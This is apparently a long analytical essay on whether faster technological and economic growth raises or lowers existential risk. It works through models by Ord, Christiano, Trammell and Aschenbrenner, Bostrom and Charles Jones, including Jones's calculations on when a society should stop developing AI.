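The case for progress might hold even if the probability of a fixed date is low. In a note to the paper, Ord supposed that final years are ten times as good as present ones. If a present year has a value of 1 and the probability of a fixed date is p, the expected change is 10p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds 10 percent. He considered this a promising defence.

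The timing of the Sun's death or a supervolcanic eruption would not depend on the pace of progress, but nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy would probably come sooner if progress were faster. Ord did not try to say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stressed that he was not arguing that progress is bad. He complained that historians and economists who praise progress rarely consider whether speeding it up would also bring the end sooner. In their models, progress often continues forever, so speeding it up always brings better years sooner, or future welfare counts for less simply because it comes later.

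Ord's analysis also does not dispute the claim that progress is better than stagnation. Some people hold that an economy needs steady growth to remain stable, which is a version of the momentum effect that Christiano found speculative. Ord thought this plausible but observed that it supports a particular pace of growth, so it might justify raising growth when the rate is 2 percent but not when it is 5 percent.

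### How much protection from nature is worth

Natural catastrophes are the clearest exception to Christiano's argument. The chance of an asteroid strike in a given year doesn't depend on how fast a civilisation develops, so one that learns to deflect asteroids sooner spends fewer years exposed to them. If the natural hazard rate is h per year until protection arrives and zero afterwards, getting protection d years earlier reduces cumulative risk by h × d.

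From how long Homo sapiens has survived, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated in 2019 that the natural extinction hazard is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. Arriving a century earlier at complete protection would therefore save at most

100 / 87,000 = about 0.11 percentage points

of risk. This is generous to progress, since it assumes that the new technology removes every natural threat. Ord's paper uses a limit of 1 in 1,000 per century, which gives a saving of 0.1 percentage points. From the longer survival of the whole genus Homo, Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also derived a tighter limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, which would cut the saving to about 0.011 percentage points. For comparison, Beckstead cited researchers who put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century above 10 percent, mostly from human causes. If human-made risk is 10 percent, a rise to 10.12 percent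 would cancel even the largest of these savings.

A reader of Christiano's essay objected that other outside threats could make the benefit larger. Aliens, for example, might arrive at a time humanity doesn't choose, and humanity's survival might depend on how advanced it was by then. Christiano put the chance of all such events, including natural disasters, at less than 0.01 percent a year, and the chance of alien contact much lower still. The reader replied that 0.01 percent a year is a lot, because it adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years.

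Christiano replied that if progress will one day end the danger, moving everything forward by a year removes one year of exposure, whether the danger would otherwise have lasted a century or ten thousand years. At his upper limit, a one-year advance reduces the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and a one-century advance would reduce it by about 1 percentage point, nearly nine times the largest figure for natural extinction. That would be a real benefit, but nobody has a way to move the whole world forward by a century.

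He also argued that preparing directly for natural disasters is cheaper than speeding up progress. Reducing next year's risk from natural disasters by 1 percent would do about as much good as raising the world's rate of progress by 1 percent for that year, and society spends so little on preparation that he would be surprised if spending on general progress did more good. Work on asteroids supports his argument. Beckstead reported about a one-in-a-million chance per century that an asteroid 10 kilometres across would hit the Earth, and astronomers had already reduced that risk substantially by finding most of the large ones nearby. Christiano acknowledged that the argument is weaker for aliens, because it isn't clear what anyone would do to prepare. The reader also doubted that people know how to change the direction of progress, whereas they have often increased its speed.

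### Danger per year or danger per invention

Natural threats are too small to determine the effect of a speed-up unless human-made risk hardly responds to speed. How it responds depends on whether danger accrues with each year or with each invention. Karnofsky's argument works for danger that accrues with each year, which is called state risk. If a stretch of development lasts ten years and carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, the hazard adds up to 0.10 and the chance of survival is e^(−0.10), or about 90.5 percent. If the world passes through the same stretch in five years, the hazard adds up to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to 95.1 percent.

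If the danger instead comes from ten inventions made during the same stretch, each with a hazard of 1 percent when introduced, the total hazard is 0.10 at either speed. The chance of survival is therefore also the same, though any catastrophe comes sooner if progress is faster. This is transition risk, and corresponds to the case in which Ord's end date moves with progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models cover danger per year, danger per invention and mixtures of the two.

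One technology can carry both kinds of danger. Nuclear weapons posed a one-time danger at the first atomic test, and the arsenals that followed pose a danger of war every year they exist. The risk of each invention may also depend on the pace of invention. If people need a fixed number of years to learn how to handle one new technology before the next arrives, a speed-up leaves them less prepared for each one, which lowers the chance of survival as well as bringing the danger forward.

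## Models in which existing technology is the danger

Karnofsky's hope that passing through danger faster is safer has an exact counterpart in growth economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how the pace of progress affects the chance that state risk, such as the yearly danger from nuclear arsenals, ever leads to a catastrophe. The December 2024 version contains their models, counterexample and simulation. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk, so society faces no trade-off between consumption and safety.

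### Moving faster along a fixed path

The first model has no government and no spending on safety. A single number, A, stands for the state of technology, both protective and dangerous. The hazard rate δ depends only on A, is always above zero, and may rise or fall as A grows.

Cumulative risk X is the hazard rate added up over time. But technology passes through each level exactly once, so one can also add the hazard up over levels. The time spent near a level is one divided by the speed of progress there, which economists write as Ȧ:

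X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

The risk at each level of technology is the hazard at that level divided by the speed of moving through it. The hazard doesn't depend on speed, so moving faster through any range of levels reduces the risk in that range and leaves the risk at other levels unchanged.

Suppose technology must pass through three stages, each lasting 20 years at the present pace. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year in the first stage, 0.5 percent in the second, 0.02 percent in the third, and negligible after that. The total hazard over the three stages is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.004 = 0.124, which gives an 88 percent chance of survival. At twice the pace, each stage lasts ten years, so the total falls to 0.062 and the chance of survival rises to 94 percent.

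The faster world is more dangerous at first. By year 20 it has been through the first two stages and accumulated a hazard of 0.06, three times the slower world's total. Someone who cares only about those 20 years therefore has a good reason to slow technology down, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their slides that concern for the short term can justify this. In this model, though, slowing down does not lower the chance that humanity ever destroys itself.

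If the hazard never falls fast enough, cumulative risk X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. A temporary speed-up can't change that, but a permanent one can sometimes make survival possible. For example, suppose the hazard is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows as 1 + t, X is infinite. If A grows as (1 + t)² instead, X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. Moving faster along the path never raises cumulative risk in these models.

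Stopping growth for good is the worst choice. A society that stays in the first stage of the example, where the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, accumulates as much hazard in 124 years as it would by going through all the stages at the ordinary pace. After 5,000 years, its chance of having survived is below 1 percent. Aschenbrenner had earlier argued in *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article for general readers in Works in Progress, that stagnation is the risky option and growth leads to safety. Going backwards wouldn't help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again, and with enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

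The paper notes two limits to its proof. First, the proof gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall, so someone who thinks technology has so far made the world more dangerous would have only blind hope as a reason to speed it up. Second, the proof applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up equally.

### Protection that keeps to the calendar

The authors' own counterexample removes the balance. Let the hazard be the product of technology and a second quantity, x:

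δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^−2.

Here x stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes, whatever happens to A. A smaller x means more protection. It starts at 1, and falls to a quarter after one unit of time and a ninth after two. Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, where k sets the pace, so

δ = (1 + t)^(k − 2).

The total hazard is X = 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and has no limit when k is 1 or more.

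| Pace of technology, k | Hazard rate | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no progress) | (1 + t)^−2 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | (1 + t)^−1.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | (1 + t)^−1.1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | (1 + t)^−1 | infinite | 0 |
| 1.5 | (1 + t)^−0.5 | infinite | 0 |

If one unit of time is a century, the hazard starts at about 1 percent a year in every row. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let k rise from below 1 to above 1, which makes a world that might have survived certain to perish.

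The hazard rate falls steadily in every row of the table. With k at 1.5, each generation would be safer than the last and might well conclude that growth was solving the problem, but the rate falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. The row without progress also conflicts with the earlier result that stagnation is fatal, which held when protection came only with technology. In this table, stagnation is the safest case because protection keeps improving while dangerous technology does not advance.

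The effect of faster growth depends on whether protection speeds up too. In the row with k at 0.5, x happens to equal A^−4, so the same history could also describe a world in which technology itself brings the protection. In that world, raising k to 1.5 turns the hazard into (1 + t)^−4.5. Cumulative risk falls from 2 to about 0.29, and the chance of survival rises from 14 to 75 percent. If protection instead depends only on time, the same increase in k cuts the chance of survival from 14 percent to zero. To learn which world they were in before k rose, the inhabitants would have to find out why protection had improved, because both worlds would have identical records of technology and danger up to then.

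Most real protection probably lies between these cases. Let x = (1 + t)^−q, where q sets the pace of protection. Then X = 1/(q − k − 1), provided that q is greater than k + 1. Suppose q is 2 and k rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Survival remains possible only if q rises above 2.5, and the odds of survival stay the same only if q rises to 3. So protection needn't speed up in the same proportion as technology, but it must still speed up a good deal.

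Some kinds of protection plausibly do take about the same number of years however fast the economy grows. Rival governments may need decades to learn to trust each other, and officials may need years of experience with a technology before they regulate it well. The serial research that Yudkowsky thought safe AI required would be another example, since extra people and money would barely speed it up. His argument against growth is structured much like the counterexample, although he was concerned with which invention comes first and the counterexample concerns a lasting danger.

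### A planner who can buy safety

At the opposite extreme, protection responds to wealth as well as it possibly could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now let a planner choose x, which becomes the share of possible consumption that society keeps. If technology would allow people to consume A, they actually consume C = A × x and give up the rest for safety. They might ban a profitable but risky production process, say, or pay for a system that detects pandemics early. The hazard rate is

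δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant and α and β are powers that describe how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to sacrifice.

The first assumption in the model is that α is above zero, so with x unchanged every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous, which is the pessimists' main premise. The second is that β is above 1, so earlier sacrifices reduce the hazard more than later ones. The third is that β is larger than α, so a society that advances can always become safer without becoming poorer. In the simulation, for example, α is 1 and β is 2. A doubling of technology then doubles the hazard if people consume all the gains. If they keep their consumption where it was, x falls to a half and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was.

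The planner maximises expected well-being and gives later years less weight, at any fixed discount rate. No special concern for the distant future is necessary. Well-being depends on consumption through

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar by almost two-thirds. Whenever γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can lift it past.

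A poor society values extra consumption highly and has a comparatively modest future to lose, so the planner keeps x at 1 and the hazard rises along with technology. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose by dying, which economists call a wealth effect. Eventually it becomes worth sacrificing some consumption for safety, so the planner begins to lower x and the hazard falls with it. This rise and fall in the hazard is called an existential risk Kuznets curve.

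After that date the planner balances two quantities. Cutting consumption by 1 percent costs an amount of well-being proportional to C^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard by about β percent, which is worth β × δ × v in the same units, where v is the expected value of civilisation's future. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v).

This equation implies that survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. In that case, v approaches a ceiling while C^(1−γ) shrinks exponentially, so the hazard also shrinks exponentially and its total is finite. If γ is exactly 1, v grows roughly in line with time and the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow for the total to be finite, as in the row of the table where k is 1. If γ is below 1, the loss from sacrifice and the value of the future grow at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. The paper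 uses 1.5 as a central estimate of γ, taken from macroeconomics.

Growth also has to stay fast enough for humanity to have any chance of lasting. If technology eventually grew only as a power of time, t^k, then k would have to be greater than 5 under the simulation's values. Linear growth (k = 1) would therefore make eventual catastrophe certain, just as stagnation would.

A speed-up does more good under the planner's policy than in the first model. It still shortens the time spent at each level, and the richer levels it brings forward now tend to be safer. It can also make people more careful before they become richer, because people who expect faster growth expect a better future, and so will accept larger sacrifices for safety once they have begun to make them.

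### What the simulation implies

In the simulation, technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 2 percent. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. Today's hazard is set at about 0.1 percent a year, a figure also used in Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, at a little under 0.2 percent, and then declines. The resulting chance that humanity survives from today onwards is about 65 percent.

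They then tried a ten-year leap, in which technology jumps by 22 percent overnight and afterwards grows at its usual rate. The world skips the next ten years of hazard, which add up to about 0.011, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain for such an enormous change. A policy that cut the hazard by a tenth at every future date would add about 2.9 points, though that would also be hard to achieve.

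Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly compare growth with patience, concluding that a permanent rise in the level of technology can eventually affect survival on a scale comparable to an equal proportional cut in the planner's discount rate. But with the simulation's values, far along the curve, 1 percent more technology lowers the hazard by only about 0.2 percent, while a 1 percent cut in the discount rate (from 2 to 1.98) lowers it by about 0.8 percent.

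The timing of the danger is more troubling than the size of these effects. Nearly all of the danger comes after the hazard has peaked, because the hazard then falls so slowly. A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.43, and the 25 years before the peak contribute less than a tenth of that. In the long run the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it halves about every 170 years. In that time, the share of possible consumption that people keep shrinks to an eighth of what it was. People still get richer, because technology grows faster than the share shrinks. The 65 percent figure assumes that governments hold to this policy for centuries without a serious lapse.

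The hazard declines faster under other assumptions. One variant, in an appendix, assumes that society surrounds each risky activity with independent safeguards, so that a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. The hazard then falls by 1 percent a year in the long run, halving about every 70 years, and the sacrifices grow much more gradually. Another variant removes an oddity of the main model, in which nobody spends on safety until the hazard peaks. Spending instead starts early and rises smoothly while the hazard is still increasing.

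The value of β also matters, and the authors chose 2 partly to make the curve easy to see. Their appendix derives another value from an estimate by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-aimed spending over a decade would reduce that decade's existential risk, which they put at 1.85 percent, by at least 0.1 percentage points. This implies a β above 86, which means that the first spending on safety reduces risk very cheaply. With the simulation's other values unchanged, the model's planner would have started spending on safety long before now. Either the estimate is far too optimistic or actual policy is far from what the planner would choose.

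### The 2020 model

Aschenbrenner had first obtained the curve in a more elaborate model. In that model, the planner also divides researchers between consumption technology and safety technology. Population growth drives progress, so a speed-up means more people at a given date instead of better technology. He concluded that faster growth during a time of perils raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and that even a short stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that faster growth makes each year more dangerous but reduces the number of dangerous years.

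He also wrote that a catastrophe may be unavoidable, despite the curve, if the hazard rises steeply with the size of the economy and each additional researcher contributes less than the last.

The 2024 paper's model is simpler and more general, but it leaves out a choice that research funders face. In the 2020 model, society could choose which technologies to develop. In the 2024 model, technology follows a path that nobody chooses, and the planner only decides how much to sacrifice at each point on it. The 2024 paper accepts that real research has a direction, and warns that its results don't apply to subsidising risky inventions that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

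Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined the 2020 paper in three forum posts. In his critique, Snodin thought some common objections were weak and some rarer ones were strong. In the last post, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, Holness-Tofts suggested that simple, abstract models not tied to any specific mechanism could offer a different kind of insight. The policy-free model in the 2024 paper, which assigns an unspecified hazard to each level of technology, is roughly of that kind. It needs the fewest economic assumptions of any part of that paper and provides the least information about whether the world will become safe.

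### Consumption, technology and war

The philosopher David Thorstad considered the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objected that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of existential risk, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technological growth. If a society can face existential risk however little it consumes, its willingness to consume less offers little protection.

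Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model is robust to this criticism. They are partly right. Technology now raises the hazard directly, even when the share that people consume stays the same. But replacing x with C/A in the hazard equation gives

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β,

and since β is larger than α, technology lowers the hazard whenever consumption stays constant. The assumption that β exceeds α has taken over the work that consumption did before. It means that giving up consumption can always buy enough safety, however advanced the technology. For a factory process that a government can ban, this seems reasonable. It is much less obvious for a pathogen that a few people could make in secret, since their decision hardly depends on how much everyone else consumes.

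The paper defends the assumption that β is larger than α on the grounds that, otherwise, people can avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. That would destroy civilisation in another way, so the speed of growth would make no difference to the outcome. This is a reason for someone choosing a growth rate to set the case aside, but it isn't evidence that the case is unlikely. Much the same is true of a danger that no spending can remove. A leftover hazard of 0.01 percent a year would eventually make a catastrophe certain, whether growth was fast or slow.

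Shulman objected to the model's planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, he argued that the level of consumption isn't the key to safety, because countries, however rich they are, can spend on war and on technology that risks a global catastrophe for fear of being conquered or falling behind. A participant who agreed with him thought other readers were treating a simple model as much stronger evidence than it was.

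A single planner has no rivals, so the model can't represent this fear. It can represent a milder problem, in which each country leaves safety to the others. Suppose ten equal countries each control a tenth of the hazard and count only their own people's future. For the same sacrifice, each gets a tenth of the reduction that a world planner would get. With the simulation's values, once all ten have begun to make sacrifices, the hazard is at least six times as high as it would be under one planner. The hazard still falls as the countries grow richer, so growth still helps.

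Fear of conquest could be worse than that, because it can stop x from responding to wealth at all. If x never falls, the hazard keeps rising with technology, and no rate of growth can prevent a catastrophe. If the rivalry ends at a date that depends on diplomacy rather than wealth, the situation resembles the counterexample, and faster growth gives the rivals more dangerous technology before the rivalry ends.

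### When slowing down could still be right

A participant in another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, argued that if risk is low today and will peak at a very high level, stopping growth might be better than continuing. Suppose a permanent stop would hold the hazard at 0.01 percent a year, while growing past the peak carries a cumulative hazard of 3. Stopping gives a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and no chance of lasting for ever. Continuing gives a 5 percent chance of each. A person who cares only about eventual survival should choose to continue, but someone who places great value on 10,000 good years might reasonably refuse. The paper under discussion notes a related problem in its own model. When γ is below 1 and catastrophe is certain anyway, faster growth can shorten civilisation's expected lifespan.

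The assumption that policy is optimal is harder to drop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's view that actual policy is far from optimal. They still put the burden of proof on those who would slow technology down, because they think only a severe and lasting policy failure would outweigh the benefit. That seems too confident. In the counterexample, x improves without limit and nobody makes a blunder, but protection's failure to speed up with technology is enough to make a catastrophe certain.

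Some commentators have drawn bolder conclusions than the paper does. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* suggests that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk, and 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) tells executives that speed is the only way to cut their exposure to danger. But the theorem is about speeding up all technology together, not AI alone. The paper also stresses that its results are no argument against regulating risky technologies. Much of the benefit it finds in growth is that strict regulation arrives sooner. A positive risk-minimising growth rate also doesn't imply that today's rate is too low. According to a passage that 2PM quotes from the December 2025 version, the risk-minimising rate can be finite once inventing is itself dangerous, though it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

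A temporary pause differs from permanent stagnation, and in this model it adds little risk. Ten years of stagnation at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would add about 0.01 to a cumulative risk of 0.43. The pause would offset this if it lowered the hazard at every later date by just 2.3 percent. It could not do so in the planner's case, because safety policy there depends on the level of technology and on expected growth, and a pause improves neither. A reduction of that size is quite conceivable if some protection improves with time alone, or if people use the pause to build it.

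*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a pause of the second sort for a single AI company. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken without the pause. Because its computing power has grown, that path uses a smaller share of the total and leaves more for safety. In one scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Such a plan lowers it to 8 percent, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the company to stay within its limits on monthly danger and total delay. These numbers rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

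## Models in which inventing is the danger

Hurrying past a dangerous level of technology helps only if the danger comes from staying there. If it comes instead from trying new things, the world faces the same experiments however fast it grows. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

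Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, a metal object and some glass were enough. Szilard would not be able to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would make people guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway.

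Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no institution reliably solves global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of the world's people as devastation, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention threatened extinction. He thinks the question is open, but that it is unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false.

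Szilard's discovery doesn't quite fit the urn metaphor, which implies that all the danger lies in the draw. The discovery would start a period of danger rather than destroy anything by itself. That period would last until someone found a defence, and faster progress might shorten it. An example of pure transition risk is an experiment that either destroys the world at once or turns out to be harmless. The models below mostly concern dangers of this kind.

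In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) argued that if Bostrom is right, someone needs to assess the size of the risk. The historical record is a poor guide to it. Suppose humanity has made 1,000 major inventions without drawing a black ball. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard starting point for someone who knows nothing else, then puts the chance of a black ball at about 1 in 1,000 for the next invention, and the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 at about one half. But a black ball would leave nobody to count it, so every surviving civilisation has a clean record, however high the risk was. Later inventions may also be more powerful than earlier ones.

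### When to stop playing

The economist Charles Jones described a "Russian roulette" theory of growth, in which nearly all new ideas raise consumption but each carries a small chance of causing massive loss of life. He asked whether a society should keep making discoveries forever or at some point decide that it consumes enough. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he found that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the feasible rate, and in some cases zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a version of the model in which inventors can also work on safety, and a society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival as it gets richer.

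Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked when a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. AI may greatly speed up growth, but it may also cause human extinction.

A simplified calculation with illustrative figures shows what the answer depends on. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction a year, and that a society which stops using it is perfectly safe from then on. Each 1 percent of growth then costs about a 0.1 percent chance of dying. If people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, this danger is as bad for them as losing 0.6 percent of their consumption, so the growth is worth having. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the ratio was roughly five in the United States in 2019.) But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. They should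 stop when

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate and δ the annual chance of extinction. Here g/δ is 10. How soon the society reaches that point depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

| Curvature, γ | Years before stopping | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
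| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

At γ = 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At γ = 2, they would stop after less than five years. At γ = 0.5, they would never stop, because the value of further consumption would always outweigh the danger, even though extinction would eventually be certain. Economists who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree completely about what to do, because they differ on how much a rich person gains from becoming richer.

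If the danger were 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ would be 5, which is below the starting ratio of six, and the society should not begin at all. The same is true if the danger is 1 percent but AI raises consumption by only 5 percent a year. This second case is realistic enough to matter. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of a journal article, argues that tasks which machines can't yet do will hold back the effect of AI on growth, possibly for decades. He thinks growth might eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all of these weak links, compared with the 2 percent or so that income per person in the United States has averaged for 150 years. If the dangerous capabilities arrive before the weak links disappear, a society would take most of the risk before it received most of the growth. (Jones went on leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for the AI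 company Anthropic, which approached him after the article had reached the proof stage.)

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Even unlimited wealth might not justify the gamble, as Faster, please! reported in a summary of Jones's paper. Utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, so infinite consumption adds only a limited amount to the value of life. With the same starting ratio of six and a γ of 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and 7 with infinite consumption, in the units of that example. A person should then accept a one-off risk of at most one in seven, or about 14 percent.

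This is too generous, because people would also have grown richer without AI. Suppose incomes would have grown 2 percent a year anyway, and people discount the future by 2 percent a year, with 1 percentage point for impatience and 1 for the annual chance of dying of ordinary causes. The highest acceptable risk then falls to about 7 percent.

Faster, please! also reported an important exception, which is that people might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. If AI halved the ordinary death rate in this example and did nothing else, the acceptable risk would be about 26 percent. Adding infinite consumption would raise it only to 30 percent. Longer lives matter so much because they offset the danger directly, since a person who might die in an AI catastrophe might otherwise have died of cancer. Extra years also don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

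But the calculation is for someone alive today who gives no weight to later generations. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing, whereas a cure for cancer delayed by 20 years would still benefit most of them. Someone who gave them full weight would accept far less risk to get the cure sooner.

### Paying to reduce the danger

Besides using AI or stopping, a society can pay to make it safer. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States accepted a large economic cost to protect lives.

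If a person has 40 years left to live, and each is worth six times a year's consumption, their remaining life is worth 240 years of consumption. Removing a 1 percent chance of extinction is then worth about 2.4 years of consumption, or 24 percent of consumption every year for a decade. People would pay less than this in practice, because giving up consumption becomes more painful the less of it is left. But the first spending on safety is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Giving up 1 percent of one year's consumption is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 24,000, even counting only the lives of people now alive.

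*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing welfare across possible futures, from great abundance to extinction after an AI with the wrong goals takes over. Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and they consider present efforts insufficient. In some of their cases, an individual would prefer that nobody develop AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. They acknowledge that the probabilities are highly uncertain. Even when the stakes are large, the right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys.

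Safety work can also lead a society to keep using a dangerous technology for longer. In the table above, halving the annual danger at γ = 2 moves the stopping point from 4.5 years to 11. The total chance of extinction then rises slightly, from 4.4 percent to 5.3 percent, because people use the safer technology for more than twice as long. They are better off by their own standards, but someone who cares mainly about survival would want them to halve the danger and still stop after 4.5 years.

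### Danger and the pace of invention

Jones's models say when a society should stop, but how fast it gets there has no effect on its total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced this with a more general assumption in the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They let the hazard rate be

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β.

A, Ȧ and x again stand for technology, the speed at which it advances and the share of possible consumption that society keeps. The new parameter ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the danger responds to speed. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous each advance becomes as technology improves. When ζ is zero, speed adds no danger of its own and the formula reduces to state risk. Jones's models correspond to ζ = 1 and α = −1, so each 1 percent advance carries the same danger whenever and however quickly it comes.

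If technology advances twice as fast, the danger per year is multiplied by 2^ζ, but each stretch of technology takes half as long, so the danger per unit of technology is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The last column of the table applies this multiplier to a stretch that, at the original speed, had a total hazard of 0.10 and a 90.5 percent chance of survival.

| ζ | Danger per year at double speed | Danger per unit of technology | Chance of surviving the stretch |
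|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.5 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 93.2% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 90.5% |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | 81.9% |

If safety policy doesn't change, acceleration lowers cumulative risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. A value of 1 means experiments are independent, so running two at once is as dangerous as running them one after the other. ζ would be above 1 if experiments made each other more dangerous, for example because the same inspectors had to watch both. It would be below 1 if several teams testing the same idea at once posed little more danger than one team.

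The real world contains state risk as well, which changes the answer when ζ is above 1. Suppose that at today's speed a stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.04 from existing technology and 0.01 from inventing, and that ζ is 2. If s is the speed as a multiple of today's, the total is

0.04/s + 0.01 × s.

The total is lowest at s = 2, where each part contributes 0.02 and the sum is 0.04, compared with 0.05 at today's speed. If the two figures are swapped, the safest speed is half of today's. The safest speed is never zero, because the first part grows without limit at very low speeds. This reasoning underlies the passage on the risk-minimising growth rate that 2PM quotes from the December 2025 version. 2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but the passage doesn't support this. With ζ at 2, slowing down from today's speed reduces risk whenever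 inventing accounts for more than half of the danger.

### When safety policy responds

These results hold x fixed. If a planner can give up more consumption as danger increases, acceleration may lower risk even when ζ is well above 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society has started making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces cumulative risk if

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1).

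With the values from the simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. With γ = 3 it would rise only to 2, because people with a higher γ find further cuts in consumption more painful and so respond less to the extra danger. Before society starts making sacrifices, the threshold stays at 1.

Suppose ζ = 2, with α set to −1 so that the hazard would follow the same path as in their simulation, and technology briefly moves at double speed. Without any response, the danger per year would quadruple. The planner responds by cutting x to about 57 percent of its previous value. Since the hazard depends on the square of x, this reduces the hazard to a third of what it would otherwise have been. The danger per year rises only to 1.32 times its old value, and because each stretch of technology takes half as long, the danger per unit of technology falls to 0.66 of its old value.

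That result favours growth, but it requires people to give up 43 percent of their consumption for as long as the acceleration lasts. No government has shown it would ask for anything like this over a technology whose dangers remain uncertain, and the people who gained most from the acceleration would have good reason to oppose the cut.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula also lets experiments share the cost of safety to an unusual degree. Suppose that halving the risk of an experiment requires halving consumption while it runs. Two experiments run in sequence then require two periods of reduced consumption, while two run at the same time require only one. This assumption is reasonable for a system that monitors wastewater for new diseases, since the system protects against every laboratory in the area at once. The assumption is wrong for protective equipment that each laboratory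 must buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the model as "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. They claim only that a policy response can move the threshold, and that it does so to the extent that safety measures cover many experiments together.

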